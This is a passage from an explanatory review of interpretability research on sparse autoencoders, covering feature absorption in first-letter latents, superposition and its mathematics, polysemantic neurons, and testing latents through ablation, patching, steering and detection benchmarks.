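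Increasing the number of active latents looks like an easy solution until one checks what else the letter latents fire on. These are averages over the 26 letters for three of the TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents:

| Active latents | Letter's tokens on which only a more specific latent fires | Precision of the letter latent | F1 of the letter latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
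| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

With 640 active latents, the typical letter latent fired on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters. Absorption disappeared because the latent fired on almost everything. An SAE with only 4,000 latents, 40 of them active, had a higher F1 than any of these, at 0.68.

### Latents for "the letter near the start"

Zhang and colleagues then asked how well the whole system of spelling concepts corresponds to the latents. They used the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They again matched each concept to the latent with the smallest firing set that covered 70% of the concept.

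Only 5% of the 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter gave a latent whose firing set matched the set of tokens starting with that letter, even with a lenient standard of 70% precision. Choosing the latent with the highest F1 instead also gave 5%. Most often, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but its firing set was 2.7 times as large as the letter's set.

The extra tokens followed a pattern. The latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Across the letters, these latents fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latents represent something closer to "the letter near the start".

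That description is rough. In "getBean" and "listBox", the B is the fourth or fifth letter but begins the second word inside the token, so "begins a part of the word" would fit both better. None of the rules they tried, such as "the letter is among the first two", described the oversized firing sets well. F1 scores were typically 0.55 to 0.65. They added the count of second-place letters after seeing their first results, so it needs repeating on another model.

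The next question was whether the latents keep the hierarchy. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the latent for "st" should fire only on tokens where the latent for "s" fires. The random sets in the last column contain as many tokens starting with the letter as the real prefixes do.

| Outcome | All 58,104 nested pairs | Two-letter prefix and its letter | Random subset and its letter |
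|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller concept's latent lies inside the larger's | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Both concepts get the same latent (or an equivalent one) | 39% | 38% | 64% |
| Neither latent lies inside the other | 29% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Larger concept has no usable latent | 30% | 34% | 34% |

(In the remaining cases, under half a percent, the order is reversed.)

The 0.8% figure is less bad than it seems. About two thirds of the pairs involve three-letter prefixes, which typically have fewer than a hundred tokens each, so there is little reason for a dictionary to have a latent for every one. Mapping "wa" to the latent for w loses a distinction but doesn't contradict the hierarchy.

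The third row is more troubling because 27% of real prefixes end up outside their letter, compared with 1.4% of random subsets. The second letter seems to be the cause. For example, "tw" belongs under "t", but in one SAE the smallest latent that covers it is the one for "w", and only 6% of that latent's tokens are also in the firing set for "t". A prefix can therefore have two parents, one for each letter, and the mapping picks the smaller one.

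The round trip from a concept to its latent and back succeeded for only 0.3% of all concepts, but for letters it succeeded in 6% of cases. In the TopK SAEs with 4,000 latents and 20 to 40 active, it succeeded for about half of the letters, so letters have fairly faithful counterparts in some settings even though the overall rate is low.

### A fault in training or a different concept?

There are two possible explanations for these results. Chanin and colleagues attribute them to the training objective, saying that the network represents "begins with s" but the sparsity penalty distorts the latent that should represent it. Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption can instead be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which is the human concept.

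Their main example comes from the SAE with 4,000 latents. The latent for S missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with s, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fires on the letters "st" wherever they occur, including in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with s. Its concept therefore overlaps with "begins with s" rather than being a narrower version of it. On words that fit both concepts, such as "stasis", the SAE activates only the "st" latent.

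None of the 7,067 absorbing latents found across 31 SAEs had a firing set inside that of the letter latent. This follows from the definition, since an absorbing latent fires where the letter latent doesn't. Even under the first diagnosis, the firing set of the latent for "short" would not lie inside that of the latent for S. A more informative result is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't begin with the letter. Many of these latents represent a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", the last of which doesn't begin with h.

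There is still strong evidence that the training objective causes absorption. In the artificial data, researchers chose the features, so a difference between human and model concepts can't explain the absorption. In Gemma, the absorption rate changes greatly with the number of active latents, although the network stays the same. In TopK SAEs with 20 active latents, the letter latent had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The letter latent was responding to those tokens but didn't fire because other latents had higher scores.

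The two diagnoses mostly explain different errors. Absorption can explain why a latent for S misses "short", but not why a latent for b fires on "getBean", because absorption only removes tokens from the set a latent fires on. Some misses fit neither diagnosis. For example, the latent for b misses many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and hardly any other latent signals the first letter in its place. Gemma seems to encode the first letter of those verbs only weakly.

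The argument that the model has a different concept also has a gap, because a probe can predict the first letter from the same activation vectors with 95.8% accuracy. The human concept is therefore available in the network even where no latent matches it, and "the letter near the start" may describe the SAE's latents better than it describes Gemma. Repeating the experiment with SAEs designed to prevent absorption could test this. If the latents for b stopped missing words but still fired on "getBean", a different training objective would not be enough to make them match the letter.

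Under either diagnosis, the entry in a mapping cannot be simple. Joining the S latent to the "st" latent with "or" would recover the 306 tokens but also include "estanding". The entry would also be far from complete. In one SAE with 65,000 latents, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

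Several groups have changed the SAE to keep general latents alongside specific ones. The best-known version, the Matryoshka SAE, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary includes the previous one and must reconstruct the activation vector by itself.

This removes much of the training advantage of absorption. If the "begins with s" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one, the "short" latent can't supply the S direction when the smallest dictionary reconstructs the input. The error is then larger unless the general latent stays active on "short". In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary SAE absorbed general features in artificial data, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size did not.

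The benefit also appears in real models. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption than other designs on Gemma-2-2b, though different training runs are not guaranteed to find the same general latents. The SAEs' narrow inner dictionaries may also make hedging worse.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) built the hierarchy in more directly, by assigning each specific latent a parent and letting the latent fire only when its parent does. On GPT-2 Small, both the tree and the Matryoshka SAEs had less first-letter absorption than a TopK SAE. Matching pursuit, a design that is also meant to learn hierarchies, had more absorption than the TopK SAE.

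But two latents can satisfy a rule about firing without being related in meaning. In one of their trees, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was active, though only weakly, whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a probe for the narrower concept. Their SAEs found many more pairs that passed both tests, but some pairs in the trees still failed, and the rigid structure left many latents that never fired.

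A third approach learns subspaces, like the block dictionaries described earlier. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found less absorption with this design than with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. With the same budget on GPT-2, the subspace design still had less absorption for families of concepts, but its reconstruction was worse.

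### From spelling to other hierarchies

First letters are an unusual concept because every "st" word begins with s by definition, whereas most hierarchies that people use have borderline cases. The tests present single tokens after a fixed prompt, so latents that depend on longer passages have little effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues also count every vocabulary entry once, which gives a rare fragment like "stal" as much weight as "short". Their scores are a poor guide to how often a latent would be wrong in ordinary text.

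The broken nesting also appeared in a few hierarchies of meaning, which they tested using lists of words. Weekdays and months often had latents of their own, but in 60% of cases these lay outside the latent for the broader group, such as time, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of SAE on image representations. They had no list of correct pairs, so for most of the SAEs they treated one latent as the parent of another if it was nearly always active when the other was. They then checked whether the parent was more general, whether its children resembled one another and whether their activation strengths agreed.

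Even the ordinary TopK SAE contained sensible groups. One of the Matryoshka SAEs placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed swimming pools and billiard tables under a single latent for "pool", apparently because the image model had learned from captions and the two share a word. Only one SAE, a Matryoshka version that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary, produced more than two levels.

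The Matryoshka SAEs reduced strict absorption, where the general latent turns off completely. A milder form remained, in which the general latent stayed on but weakened as the specific one grew stronger, much like the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data. This weakening is not always an error, since a picture of an egg can be stronger evidence for "egg" than for "chicken". Grandien and colleagues therefore look at the average over many images.

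The SAE with an explicit hierarchy did worst on meaning. Its child latents fired together with their parents, as the design requires, but were often no more specific than the parents, and many had no clear interpretation. A researcher who took "narrower" relations directly from that SAE's structure would record mostly wrong entries. She would still have to compare each pair's firing sets with the human concepts, as she would for a latent with no assigned parent.

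## How superposition breaks the comparison with databases

Most of the mismatches so far have a counterpart in databases. A latent that is broader than a concept resembles the "phone" field, and absorption resembles clerks leaving a field blank. Superposition has no such counterpart, because when a network stores features this way, the value a researcher reads for one feature depends on which other features are active. In a database, a customer's "work phone" entry doesn't change when someone fills in her email address, even if the "work phone" column has other flaws.

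### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, a network has two features and only one number in which to store them. Each feature is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the network stores the difference:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

The reading for the first feature is ReLU(h), which equals h if h is positive and zero otherwise. The reading for the second is ReLU(−h). Suppose each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other.

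| Active features | Share of inputs | h | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Best linear estimate of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only feature 1 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only feature 2 | 9% | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Both | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU readings are correct except when both features are active, because the features then cancel. This happens on 1% of inputs, but feature 1 is active on just 10%, so the readings miss a tenth of its occurrences. No method can recover them from h, because h is also zero when neither feature is active.

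A bookkeeper could create the same problem by recording only each customer's payments minus charges. A customer with $50 of each would look like one with no transactions. But storing only the difference can reduce a network's error. Storing only feature 1 and always using the average for feature 2 would give an average squared error of 0.09, while storing the difference gives 0.02. With these readings, sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever each feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

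Recovering both features from h depends on the ReLU. The best linear estimate of feature 1 is 0.1 + 0.5h, which gives −0.4 whenever feature 2 is active alone. It explains 50% of the variance in feature 1, compared with 89% for the ReLU reading. If each feature were active on only 1% of inputs, the ReLU reading would explain 99%, but the linear estimate would still explain 50%. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the network represents.

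### Triangles and pentagons

Much of this theory grew out of small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues described in 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values $f$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and $b$ is a list of constants. Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were active and how much an error on each one counted. In the trained networks, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the rest were left out. The directions of features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

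In a triangle, three features share a plane, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 here. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to 0. If two features are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and every reading is 0.

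A pentagon also has positive overlaps. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 gives both of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. Setting the constants in $b$ to −0.31 removes those false readings but also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would generalize to real networks.

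### Thousands of small overlaps

Overlaps can be much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, but their total has a lower limit. For $d$ directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ of length one in $m$ dimensions,

$$\sum_{i\neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

The proof uses the $d \times d$ matrix of overlaps, which has ones on the diagonal because each direction's overlap with itself is 1. The matrix has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to $d$. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all $m$ of them equal $d/m$. The minimum is therefore $d^2/m$, and subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

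For example, Gemma-2-2b's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. If they held 16,384 features, the average squared overlap would be at least 0.00037, so a typical overlap would be about 0.02.

An overlap of 0.02 hardly matters for one pair of features, but a feature's reading includes its overlaps with all the other active features. If these overlaps have random signs and $k$ other features are active at strength 1, they typically disturb the reading by about $0.02\sqrt{k}$. The table gives approximate results when a feature counts as active if its reading exceeds 0.5, assuming that the disturbances follow a normal distribution.

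| Active features | Typical disturbance of a reading | Inactive features that read as active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | Almost none |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 80 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 1,600 |

With 40 active features, there is one false detection for every three inputs. With 100, there are almost as many false detections as real ones. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual setting as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

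With 40 features active at a time, the average feature is inactive on 99.8% of inputs, so most of the error in its raw reading comes from inputs where the correct value is zero. The threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of that error, but a linear reading cannot. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear reading explains on average at most $m/d$ of their variance, which is 50% for two features in one dimension and 14% for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions.

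### How many dimensions are enough?

The number of dimensions needed depends on the decoder, which in this theory means the method that turns an activation vector back into feature values. (In an SAE, this is the job of the encoder.)

Sparse optimization is a stronger method than applying a ReLU. Its standard form finds the feature values with the smallest total that reproduce the activation vector exactly. In the triangle, suppose features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1. The values (1, 1, 0) reproduce the vector, but so do (2, 2, 1), because adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the vector. The first set has the smaller total, so the method recovers both features at full strength, whereas the ReLU reading gave 0.5 for each. It still fails if all three features are equally active, because (0, 0, 0) also reproduces the vector.

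Shi and colleagues compare how the required number of dimensions grows with $k$, the largest number of features that can be active at once.

| Decoder | Dimensions needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Nearly proportional to $k^2$ | Every reading is within a fixed error, for every combination of up to $k$ features with bounded values |
| Linear map followed by a ReLU or similar function | Exact growth rate unknown | Depends on the function and the inputs |
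| Sparse optimization | Proportional to $k\log(d/k)$ | Exact values, if the directions are suitable |
| Any method at all | Depends on what the vector retains | None for two combinations that produce the same vector |

With 16,384 features, doubling $k$ from 40 to 80 roughly quadruples the requirement for a linear map but raises it by only about 77% for sparse optimization. For both decoders, the requirement grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so adding rare features to a network raises it only slightly as long as they don't increase the number active at once.

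The square comes from the way overlaps add up. Once there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, the largest overlap must be on the order of $1/\sqrt{m}$. If $k$ overlaps of that size shift a reading in the same direction, the error is about $k/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ must grow with $k^2$ to keep the error small. This argument covers only one way of choosing the linear map, but Garg and co-authors proved in 2026 that other choices can't do much better. Their result is for the worst case, so a linear map that only has to be accurate on average may need fewer dimensions.

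Sparse optimization also complicates interpretation because it may recover features that the network itself cannot access, a concern Bricken and colleagues raised. Recovering a feature accurately shows that the information is in the vector, but not that the next layer uses it.

### What this means for a mapping

Superposition rules out the simplest mapping, a lookup table with one row per neuron that gives the concept for each range of activation values. In the two-feature example, the table could list feature 1 for an activation of 1 and feature 2 for −1, but it would have no correct entry for 0. With more neurons, the other activations may resolve the ambiguity, but the researcher then has to look at the whole activation vector to identify one concept.

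Recall also depends on which concepts appear together in the test inputs. In the two-feature network, feature 1 would have perfect recall if the test showed one feature at a time, 90% recall on ordinary inputs, and 50% recall on inputs from a subject where feature 2 accompanied it half the time. A researcher should therefore also test a latent for French on French text about many subjects, including text that mixes French with code or citations. Low recall doesn't prove interference, though, because absorption can also lower recall, even when the features are perpendicular.

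Correlations between features can make such errors harder to notice. Features that rarely occur together can share space and seldom interfere, so the worst interference may occur on unusual combinations that a random sample hardly includes. An attacker can create such combinations. Elhage and colleagues changed their toy networks' inputs by at most a tenth of the average input, aiming to cause as much error as possible. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes. In a later experiment on artificial data, the directions became perpendicular once there were as many dimensions as classes, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

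The researcher also has to infer which features the network has. A database engineer may dispute what a field called "area" means, but she can see that the field exists. A feature in superposition has no field of its own, so even the claim that it exists depends on assumptions about how many features are active at once and how they combine.

### When the list of terms comes back

Under the right conditions, sparse recovery can produce something like a list of terms. Suppose the researcher already knows every feature's direction. Two combinations of up to $k$ features can produce the same activation vector only if some set of up to $2k$ directions cancels out. If no such set exists, every activation vector has just one explanation in terms of $k$ or fewer features. The triangle fails this condition for $k = 2$, since its three directions cancel. (ReLU and sparse optimization could still read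 some of its combinations because they also assumed that no feature has a negative value.)

A practical method needs a stronger condition, so that almost-cancelling directions don't cause trouble. The standard one is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Wf\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert f\rVert^2$$

for some small $\delta$ and every $f$ with at most $2k$ nonzero values. In other words, compressing a sparse combination barely changes its length. Suitable random directions have this property with high probability, but a network's directions come from training, so someone has to check them.

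The researcher also has to find the directions. An engineer who restores a compressed backup has the program that unpacks it, but the researcher has only the compressed data. An SAE can reconstruct activation vectors well without finding the correct directions. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues collected, an SAE trained on artificial data explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. With another kind of artificial data and a different rule for matching directions, recovery was almost complete. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues gives conditions under which the list is unique, but those conditions are assumptions about the network.

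Each type of SAE adds its own assumptions about the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that the encoders of several common SAEs project their inputs onto a fixed set of allowed values, and that this set limits which concepts a latent can pick out. A ReLU SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

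They tested this on clusters of points in a plane, including one that no straight line could separate from the others. ReLU latents had low F1 scores for that cluster, while a new design called SpaDE had high scores for both it and an easily separable cluster. SpaDE measures the distance from an input to a set of learned example points, and it can use more latents for some inputs than for others. Their results on an image model and a small language model were similar. Two researchers who used different SAEs could therefore get different vocabularies from the same network, even if both trained their SAEs well.

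When all these conditions hold, the comparison with databases becomes useful again. The researcher has terms with stable identities and can ask whether each is broader or narrower than a human concept. She still has to solve for all the active terms together, but she gets a list of them.

It is unclear how often real networks meet the conditions. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026) that ample evidence suggests networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. The most direct test would be to list features, choose a decoder and an error tolerance, and count how many of those features the decoder can read from one layer. If the count exceeds the layer's number of dimensions, the layer has superposition for that list. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network in their survey.

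The existing evidence is less direct. In a 2023 study of the Pythia language models, single neurons responded to a compound word but also to unrelated phrases, and the summed activations of three such neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. This is expected if features are spread over shared neurons. It doesn't show that there were more features than neurons, and the compound might itself be a combination of simpler features.

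### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The traditional explanation is superposition, meaning that the network had more features than neurons, so two unrelated features share this one. A competing explanation is that the neuron detects a single pattern that people have no everyday word for.

*what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how to test whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a pattern they share. If the neuron detected "sleekness", for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that such neurons responded only to cats and cars, which seemed to support superposition.

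But this test can reject only the patterns that somebody thinks to try. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to Inception v1 and concluded that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that he traced the neuron's responses to a V shape common to cats and cars, which testing with snakes and ferrets would not reveal.

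Cammarata argues that if a network mixed features only because it lacked space, it could mix them in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from what a neuron groups together. He thinks that most of these groupings are instead a form of generalization, which he calls recursive generalization. He blames the incoherent late layers of Inception v1 on architectural problems, made worse by weak tools for studying neurons. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

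This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the confusion in that layer, since the improved model was no larger. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are the right units, because people can find convincing patterns in meaningless directions too, as the annotators did in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

*Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because knowing what neurons represent doesn't explain what the network does with them.

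The two explanations are also compatible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a concept can be a coherent, reusable unit for a network without having a natural human description. The forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that superposition could be real even if many of the features in it match no concept people would recognise. For example, a network might detect V shapes and also store that feature in superposition with thousands of others.

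### Other ways for a neuron to look polysemantic

A neuron can also respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This happens when the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with individual neurons, or when the training loss rewards a neuron for responding to two features.

Accidents early in training can also cause features to share a neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that random starting weights, regularization and noise can align several features with the same neuron, and that training then reinforces the arrangement. Such collisions are common even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If each of 512 features were assigned to one of 512 neurons at random, about 63% of the features would share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, about 5% of them still would.

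Some calculations also mix their inputs on purpose. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

One neuron might then respond to $x+y$ and another to $x-y$. Someone who varied one input at a time would conclude that the first neuron responds to two unrelated quantities, although there are only two features and two dimensions.

Words with several meanings can also mislead researchers. A neuron that fires on "bank" in articles about finance and in articles about rivers may simply represent the word, a naming mismatch like the one with "area". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests for this by taking the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two senses and dividing it by the spread of the activations. A result above 2 means that the neuron distinguishes the senses, while a result below 0.5 in a fairly active neuron means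 that it responds to both in much the same way. Counting neurons of the second kind as evidence of superposition would be a mistake, because they may represent only the word.

A neuron's effect on the output may also be easier to understand than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on both a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention that name.

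Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's activations at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. We would expect this to be much more common if neurons were arbitrary mixtures of concepts, because a neuron's output is a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The estimate depends on the tool they used to translate output vectors into concepts. A neuron could pass on something that later layers use but that the tool can't translate into a concept.

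Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, take a middle position on how many meanings a neuron has. They group the small circuits involving a neuron into modes, and find that some neurons have one mode and others have several. One neuron is mostly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A mapping could give each mode its own row and use the rest of the circuit to identify which mode applies, as the flag does for Kent's shared field. That would require a larger table, but not necessarily an SAE.

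### Tests that could separate the explanations

A researcher who wants to know why a neuron responds to cats and cars can compare what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Unrelated features share a neuron for lack of room | Unrelated features share a neuron by accident | The neuron detects one unnamed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the proposed pattern without a cat or a car | Little response | Little response | Strong response |
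| Show cats and cars without the pattern | Strong response | Strong response | Little response |
| Retrain with a different seed | Groupings mostly change | Groupings mostly change | The same grouping tends to return |
| Make the layer wider | Sharing declines | Sharing declines | The pattern remains |
| Count the features that a decoder can read from the layer | More than the layer has dimensions | Possibly fewer | Either is possible |

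The first two tests take the least work. To test for the V shape, she could use drawings of plain Vs, cats seen from behind and cars seen from the side. She should choose the pattern from one set of pictures and test it on another, because with enough freedom she could find some shared shape in any group of pictures. A negative result would rule out the V shape but not other shared patterns.

Retraining with different seeds would not fully settle whether cats and car fronts share neurons because they look alike. The two seldom appear in the same picture, so any training run can combine them with little interference, and the pairing might return even if they have nothing visual in common. To control for this, a researcher could check whether cats also share neurons with things that are equally rare in pictures of cats but have no V shape.

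Even if Cammarata's explanation held for every neuron, superposition could remain elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each adds its output to a shared activation vector of only 4,096 numbers, so their output directions must overlap, however clear each neuron's meaning is. A researcher who records the neurons directly can see which ones were active. But if she has only the shared vector, as when she trains an SAE on it, she has to infer each neuron's contribution from the sum.

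## Testing a correspondence by changing the model's activations

Data integrators often judge a mapping between two databases by having a program use it to rewrite a query written for one database so that it runs on the other, then comparing the answers.

Suppose a company searches its old database for every customer with a "phone" and gets 800 names. The new database holds the same customers, so the query rewritten for it should return the same 800. If the mapping between the databases replaces "phone" with "home phone", the query returns only 500. If it replaces "phone" with "home phone, work phone or cell phone", the query returns 790, because the other ten customers gave only a fax number.

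The mapping is good enough for a phone survey but not for a safety recall that has to reach everyone. It also doesn't determine which new field each old number should go into, so it may work for reading numbers but not for writing them.

*Enhancing SPARQL Query Rewriting for Complex Ontology Alignments* (Ondo, Capus and Bousso, 2025) describes a program that rewrites queries between ontologies about conferences. It turns "conference papers with a decision that is an acceptance" into "papers whose accepted value is true". Ondo and colleagues tried it on four phrasings of a question. The rewritten query is right for papers that "have been reviewed and accepted". Another phrasing covers papers that have received a decision about acceptance, which should include rejected papers, but the query leaves them out. Ondo and colleagues evaluated the queries themselves, but comparing the answers on a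 real list of papers would expose the difference.

Comparing answers also helps with complex correspondences, because two different expressions may return the same records. *Towards evaluating complex ontology alignments* (Zhou, Thiéblin and colleagues, 2020) describes such correspondences as a challenge for existing evaluation methods.

### Removing, replacing and strengthening a latent

Researchers can test whether a latent represents a concept by changing the latent's value and observing the model's behaviour. If a latent represents French, removing it should make the model worse at continuing French text without affecting its arithmetic, and a test should check both predictions.

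To set latent $i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, the researcher replaces the activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the latent's current value and $d_i$ its direction. This formula keeps the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the researcher passed on only the SAE's reconstruction, the model would lose that part too, and she might wrongly attribute the damage to the latent.

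The choice of $\alpha$ gives three kinds of intervention.

- Ablation sets $\alpha$ to zero, or to the latent's average. If behaviour changes, something along that direction matters on those inputs. If nothing changes, the latent may have been silent already, or other latents may carry the same information.
- Patching sets $\alpha$ to the latent's value on another input, such as the French translation of an English sentence. If the output switches to match the other input, the latent carries enough of the difference between the two. It may carry other things as well. Researchers also patch groups of latents or whole activation vectors.
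- Steering sets $\alpha$ high, or adds a multiple of $d_i$, when the concept is absent. If the concept then appears in the output, the direction can produce it. The model may still not produce it that way normally, since such high values may never occur by themselves.

Makelov and colleagues used patching in a way that closely resembles comparing query answers. In their sentences about Mary and John, they changed a name represented in GPT-2 Small's activations by removing one latent and adding another. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as when they patched in the activation from a sentence containing the new name.

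An edit could pass this test by replacing the whole content of the sentence. Swapping two latents would do this if a dictionary had one latent for every combination of names and word order. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Two newer types of SAE did about as well as directions computed from labelled examples, but the team had trained those SAEs only on sentences from this task. The older type did worse, and worse still when trained on general text.

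### Latents as detectors

Detecting a concept doesn't require any intervention, so a latent can be a useful detector even if the model never uses it. Its practical value depends on whether it detects the concept better than other methods do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained on activations from Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some classifiers used up to 128 latents, while others applied standard methods to the whole activation vector.

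The researchers expected latents to help most when data were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. On average, latents gave no improvement in any of these conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, someone choosing each task's method by validation score would have picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than if latents had not been an option.

Some individual latents were excellent detectors, but only within limits. One for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. It is good enough for searching English text for "living room" but not for multilingual monitoring.

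Latents can also help explain why a classifier works. One latent separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues were also able to find this flaw with an ordinary classifier, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

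### Good detectors can be poor controls

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma models. To score steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 separately for the presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent reply about the right concept scores zero if it completely ignores the instruction.

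| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

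The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar gap for scores that link latents to a model's answer. The typical score was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering, and the two had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model.

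*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing latents that mainly respond to words in the input from latents that mainly promote words in the output. Few do both strongly. One latent in an early layer activates on "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer promotes "hair", although it activates most strongly on other words, and steering with it produced sensible sentences about hair.

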